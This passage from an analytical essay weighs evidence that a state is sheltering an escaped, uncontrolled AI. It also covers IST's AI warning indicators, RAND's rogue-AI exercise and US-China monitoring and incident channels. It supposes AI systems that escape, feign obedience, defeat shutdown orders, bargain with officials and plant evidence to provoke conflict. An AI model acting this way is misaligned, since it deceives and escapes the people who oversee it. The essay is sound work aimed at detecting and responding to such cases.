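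He also assumes that people will still have access to the important information, which may not be true in a host state. The AI might be obeying officials only while it needs their chips and electricity, and no human source would know. An insider could truthfully report that it had obeyed every order so far, and the officials could sincerely believe that they controlled it.

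## Telling a sheltered AI from other explanations

If a state has unexplained chips, an unacknowledged data center and hackers who have suddenly improved, four main explanations could fit. The state may be sheltering an uncontrolled AI, running a secret AI program of its own, or using a stolen model that it fully controls. Or it may have no secret project, only ordinary growth in computing, some smuggling and better hacking tools.

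The table shows how well each explanation predicts each sign. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has observed a case of sheltering.

| Sign | Sheltered uncontrolled AI | Secret national program | Stolen model under state control | Ordinary growth or smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained chip imports | Possible, perhaps late | Likely | Possible | Likely where chips are restricted |
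| Large unacknowledged data center | Possible | Likely | Possible | Uncommon |
| Sudden jump in hacking | Likely if the state uses the AI for it | Possible | Likely | Possible, from public tools |
| Payments through front companies | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely where chips are restricted |
| Weights or writing that match an unreleased model known to have escaped | Likely | Very unlikely | Likely if the state stole that model | Very unlikely |
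| Attacks that continue after the state tries to stop them | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, from criminals or contractors |
| Staff who cannot stop or retrain the system | Likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Officials who bargain with the system | Likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Chips and buildings are, if anything, better evidence of a secret national AI program than of sheltering. A state needs a lot of hardware to train its own models, but it can start sheltering an AI with the hardware it already has.

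A match with an escaped model is much more informative, because it nearly rules out a domestic program and ordinary growth as explanations. But it does not show whether the state is sheltering the model or stole it. To use invented numbers, if states stole models 20 times as often as they sheltered them, and both produced a match equally often, the chance of sheltering after a match would be 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. That chance would be higher if the developer's logs showed that the system copied itself out and that no intruder had entered. Even then, the state's spies might have captured a copy later and brought it under control.

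Evidence about who is in charge distinguishes sheltering from the other three explanations. Examples could include an engineer's account of a shutdown order that the system defeated, or a record of what officials promised the system in return for its work. Nearly all of this evidence would come from inside the project. The main exception is attacks that continue against the government's wishes.

No external feature of a data center can rule out that the AI inside is under control, whereas the lack of power lines at Al Kibar ruled out a power station.

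### Combining several signs

If signs are independent, analysts can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In an invented example, the odds that a particular state is sheltering an AI start at 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1 percent. Analysts then find four signs, with ratios of 3, 2, 4 and 2. These multiply to 48, so the odds become 48 to 999, or about 4.6 percent. An insider then supplies a document with a ratio of 100, which raises the odds to 4,800 to 999, or about 83 percent.

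| Evidence so far | Ratio, if independent | Chance of sheltering | Ratio, allowing for overlap | Chance of sheltering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1% | | 0.1% |
| Unexplained chip imports | 3 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Unacknowledged data center | 2 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.3% |
| Jump in hacking | 4 | 2.3% | 4 | 1.2% |
| Unusual payments | 2 | 4.6% | 2 | 2.3% |
| Insider document | 100 | 83% | 100 | 71% |

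The last two columns correct a mistake in the simple calculation. Chips have to go somewhere, so a state with a secret national program will often have both the imports and the building. Imagine 1,000 host states and 1,000 other states:

- Among the host states, 300 have unexplained imports, 300 have an unacknowledged data center, and 240 have both.
- Among the other states, 100 have the imports, 150 have the data center, and 80 have both.

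The ratio for finding both the chip imports and the data center is 240 to 80, or 3. Multiplying their separate ratios, 300 to 100 for the imports and 300 to 150 for the data center, would wrongly give 6. In either group, 80 percent of the states with the imports also have the data center, so an analyst who already knows about the imports learns nothing more from finding it. Using 3 instead of 6 lowers the chance of sheltering from 4.6 to 2.3 percent before the document, and from 83 to 71 percent after it.

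The other signs might overlap too, since a secret national program could explain both the better hacking and the unusual payments. If the joint ratio for all four signs were only 3, the chance would be 0.3 percent before the document and 23 percent after it. The American case against Iraq in 2002 had this weakness, because a rocket program explained most of the evidence about the aluminum tubes.

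A ratio of 100 may also be too high for a document that someone could have forged. The ratio would be 100 if a genuine document surfaced in 10 percent of real cases and a convincing forgery surfaced in 0.1 percent of the others. But forgers would probably concentrate on states already under suspicion. If 1 percent of those states were the subject of a convincing forgery, the ratio would be 10, and the final chance would be 19 percent instead of 71.

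The starting odds matter just as much. If they were 1 to 99,999, the corrected evidence would leave a chance of only about 2.3 percent, even with the document counted at its full ratio of 100. Analysts should therefore report their likelihood ratios as well as a final percentage, so that officials with a different view of the base rate can calculate their own.

### A warning framework for AI behavior

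The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published the warning framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in February 2026. The framework draws mainly on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. Its Indications and Warning method dates from the Cold War, when US agencies used it to notice preparations for an attack, such as a buildup of military equipment.

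The framework's seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating people or exploiting vulnerable users
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorization
- competently pursuing a goal that its designers did not intend
- drifting away from safe behavior after release

The framework then rates the overall danger on a scale from 0 to 5.

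| Level | What observers have documented |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
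| 5 | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applied when they wrote. They also acknowledge that control could fail in unforeseen ways, that systems might already be in wide use by Level 4, and that an AI can act faster than people can respond.

The scale can be hard to apply. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused measurable harm, and the agents had clearly acquired resources without authorization. But the attack came from one company's internal tests, not from widespread incidents in real use. It therefore met some of the conditions for Level 4 but not others, and the definitions don't make clear whether a case must meet all of them.

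An uncontrolled AI would get the same rating whether it was hiding on stolen servers or running in a defense ministry. A framework for watching states would need several additions:

- **A baseline for each country.** It would cover chips, large data centers, specialists and the state's hacking record.
- **A rate for look-alikes.** Each sign needs an estimate of how often it occurs in similar countries that are not sheltering an AI.
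- **Separate evidence of control.** Signs of a large computing project should not raise the rating for whether the government directs the AI.
- **A record of what collectors could see.** Finding no hidden data center means little if nobody had suitable pictures of the region.
- **A trigger.** A developer's report of an escape should start a search, beginning with states that have spare computing capacity and a reason to help.

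Such a framework should also rate confidence separately from danger, as US officials did for each of their judgments about Al Kibar. A single number from 0 to 5 cannot distinguish a weakly supported suspicion about a very dangerous system from solid evidence about a minor one.

IST's rule for combining indicators would not transfer well either. It raises the level when two or three indicators occur together, which is reasonable for different kinds of misbehavior in one AI system. But chips, buildings and front companies often occur together for innocent reasons. Raising the level each time another one appeared would repeat the mistake of multiplying ratios for related signs.

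### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI attack

Officials may have to choose a response before they know which explanation is correct. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise about that problem. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time.

Each group had 11 to 14 players, for a total of 50. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

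In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries suffer similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

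The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An uncontrolled AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

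The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against an AI. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive action.

Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. For other measures, players wanted a way to quickly trace an AI agent to its owner or origin, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In all four runs, they also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing an uncontrolled AI.

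The exercise did not include a host state. If China were sheltering the AI, the players' preferred response to an uncontrolled AI would mean asking China for help against a system it was protecting. If a third country were the host, the United States and China might both want to act but disagree about the evidence. A sheltered AI would therefore be harder to respond to than any of the attackers the players considered.

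The exercise is useful evidence of what knowledgeable people think they would need in such a crisis, but much weaker evidence of how a government would behave. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and nine of the 12 in one run were junior analysts. The players had no preparation and faced no real consequences. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and mostly report common themes. They also designed the scenario to emphasize loss of control, so its appearance there is not evidence of how likely it is.

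The second turn also gave the players a confirmed answer after one week, which real officials might not have. The two companies in the Hugging Face case needed nine days.

### Can governments observe enough for deterrence to work?

Some strategists want governments to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under their proposal, no state would try to gain permanent dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain), because it would expect rivals to disable its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles.

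The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often could not, for four reasons:

- Chips, computing capacity and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better methods can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little hardware.
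- A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to notice it and respond.
- Many laboratories work on advanced AI, some at several sites, so there is too much to watch.
- The necessary spying could itself provoke a conflict, particularly since the same agents could steal the technology.

These problems could cause errors in both directions. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new AI design that needed no unusual hardware. Fear of missing such a design makes a mistaken attack more likely, because each side may strike early in case the other is further ahead than it looks.

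Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang already call for ways to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, and expect AI to help with verification eventually. AI Frontiers doubts that governments could make this distinction accurately and in time, and says the necessary AI tools do not exist yet. But it sees the deterrence proposal as a starting point that better measures and clear thresholds could improve.

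*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a more detailed case for monitoring while conceding much of the criticism. Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination. It can also produce evidence before the model is finished. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Both could keep developing AI, with some warning of what the other was doing.

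He thinks the main difficulty is that better monitoring also makes spying easier. Records that prove a training run stayed within a limit could also reveal a laboratory's methods, or how quickly a country could mobilize its chips in a crisis. States would therefore restrict what they shared. The remaining uncertainty would give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying further. He suggests a monitoring system that lets inspectors confirm compliance without learning much else, and lets the inspected state check what they learned. He accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

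Daley also stresses that no instrument can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

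Both sides of this dispute mainly consider states that are developing stronger AI. A sheltered AI that already exists would be harder to observe, because it can run on a few dozen chips without a large training run. Daley's reply to the critics would therefore help only if the host state tried to train a successor.

An agreement like the one he considers could still make some signs more informative. A government that had agreed to declare its large computing projects would have fewer ordinary reasons to hide one, so an undeclared project would be stronger evidence of something unusual.

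### Comparing a false accusation with a missed case

A false accusation could end useful cooperation, expose the sources behind it, or start a war. It would also make later warnings less credible. An uncontrolled AI might even plant evidence to provoke a false accusation, since two governments in a confrontation would be less likely to search for the AI together.

A missed case could be worse in the long run, because the AI would have time to copy itself, gain hardware and make its host more dependent on it. But outsiders who miss it at first may find it later. The harm from waiting depends on what the AI can do and how quickly it is improving, which outsiders may not know.

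The evidence that justifies an action depends on what the action would cost if the suspicion were wrong. In a simple model, a government should act if the chance that the suspicion is correct exceeds

harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + harm prevented if right).

The units of harm in this table are invented.

| Response | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented if right | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet inquiry | 1 | 50 | 2% |
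| Public accusation | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Military strike | 400 | 100 | 80% |

On these numbers, the corrected figure of 2.3 percent from the four outside signs is just enough to justify a quiet inquiry. After the insider's document, the corrected figure of 71 percent would justify a public accusation but not a strike. The uncorrected 83 percent, which counts the chips and the building as independent evidence, would justify both, so this error could decide whether a government goes to war.

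A strike would also prevent less harm if the AI had copies elsewhere. If it prevented 25 units of harm instead of 100, the chance needed to justify it would rise to 94 percent.

Even a quiet inquiry could alert the host, a risk not shown in the table. The host can then move the model within hours and hide or disperse the chips soon afterwards. Investigators might prefer to collect more evidence before inquiring, unless they thought the AI was about to cause serious harm.

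### Channels for raising a suspicion

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel like the one RAND's players wanted. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

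The White House announced an agreement five days later, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping. Its statement refers to a "communication channel for SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

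Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

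Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would be useful if an American or Chinese system escaped, because the developer's government could describe the system and ask the other to watch for it. Asking whether the other government is sheltering the system would be much more hostile. A government would deny it whether or not it was true, so a denial would be weak evidence. A government that was sheltering the system might also use the channel to find out how much its rival knew. The answer would be more informative if it came with something investigators could check, such as access to a particular site.

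The agreement also covers only two countries. A government that suspected a third country could raise the matter privately, share its evidence with allies, or take it to the UN Security Council, which did little about Syria's reactor. Companies can contact each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, but they have no power to inspect a foreign government's data center. No international body can receive evidence of a sheltered AI and ask the suspected state for access, as the IAEA can in nuclear cases.
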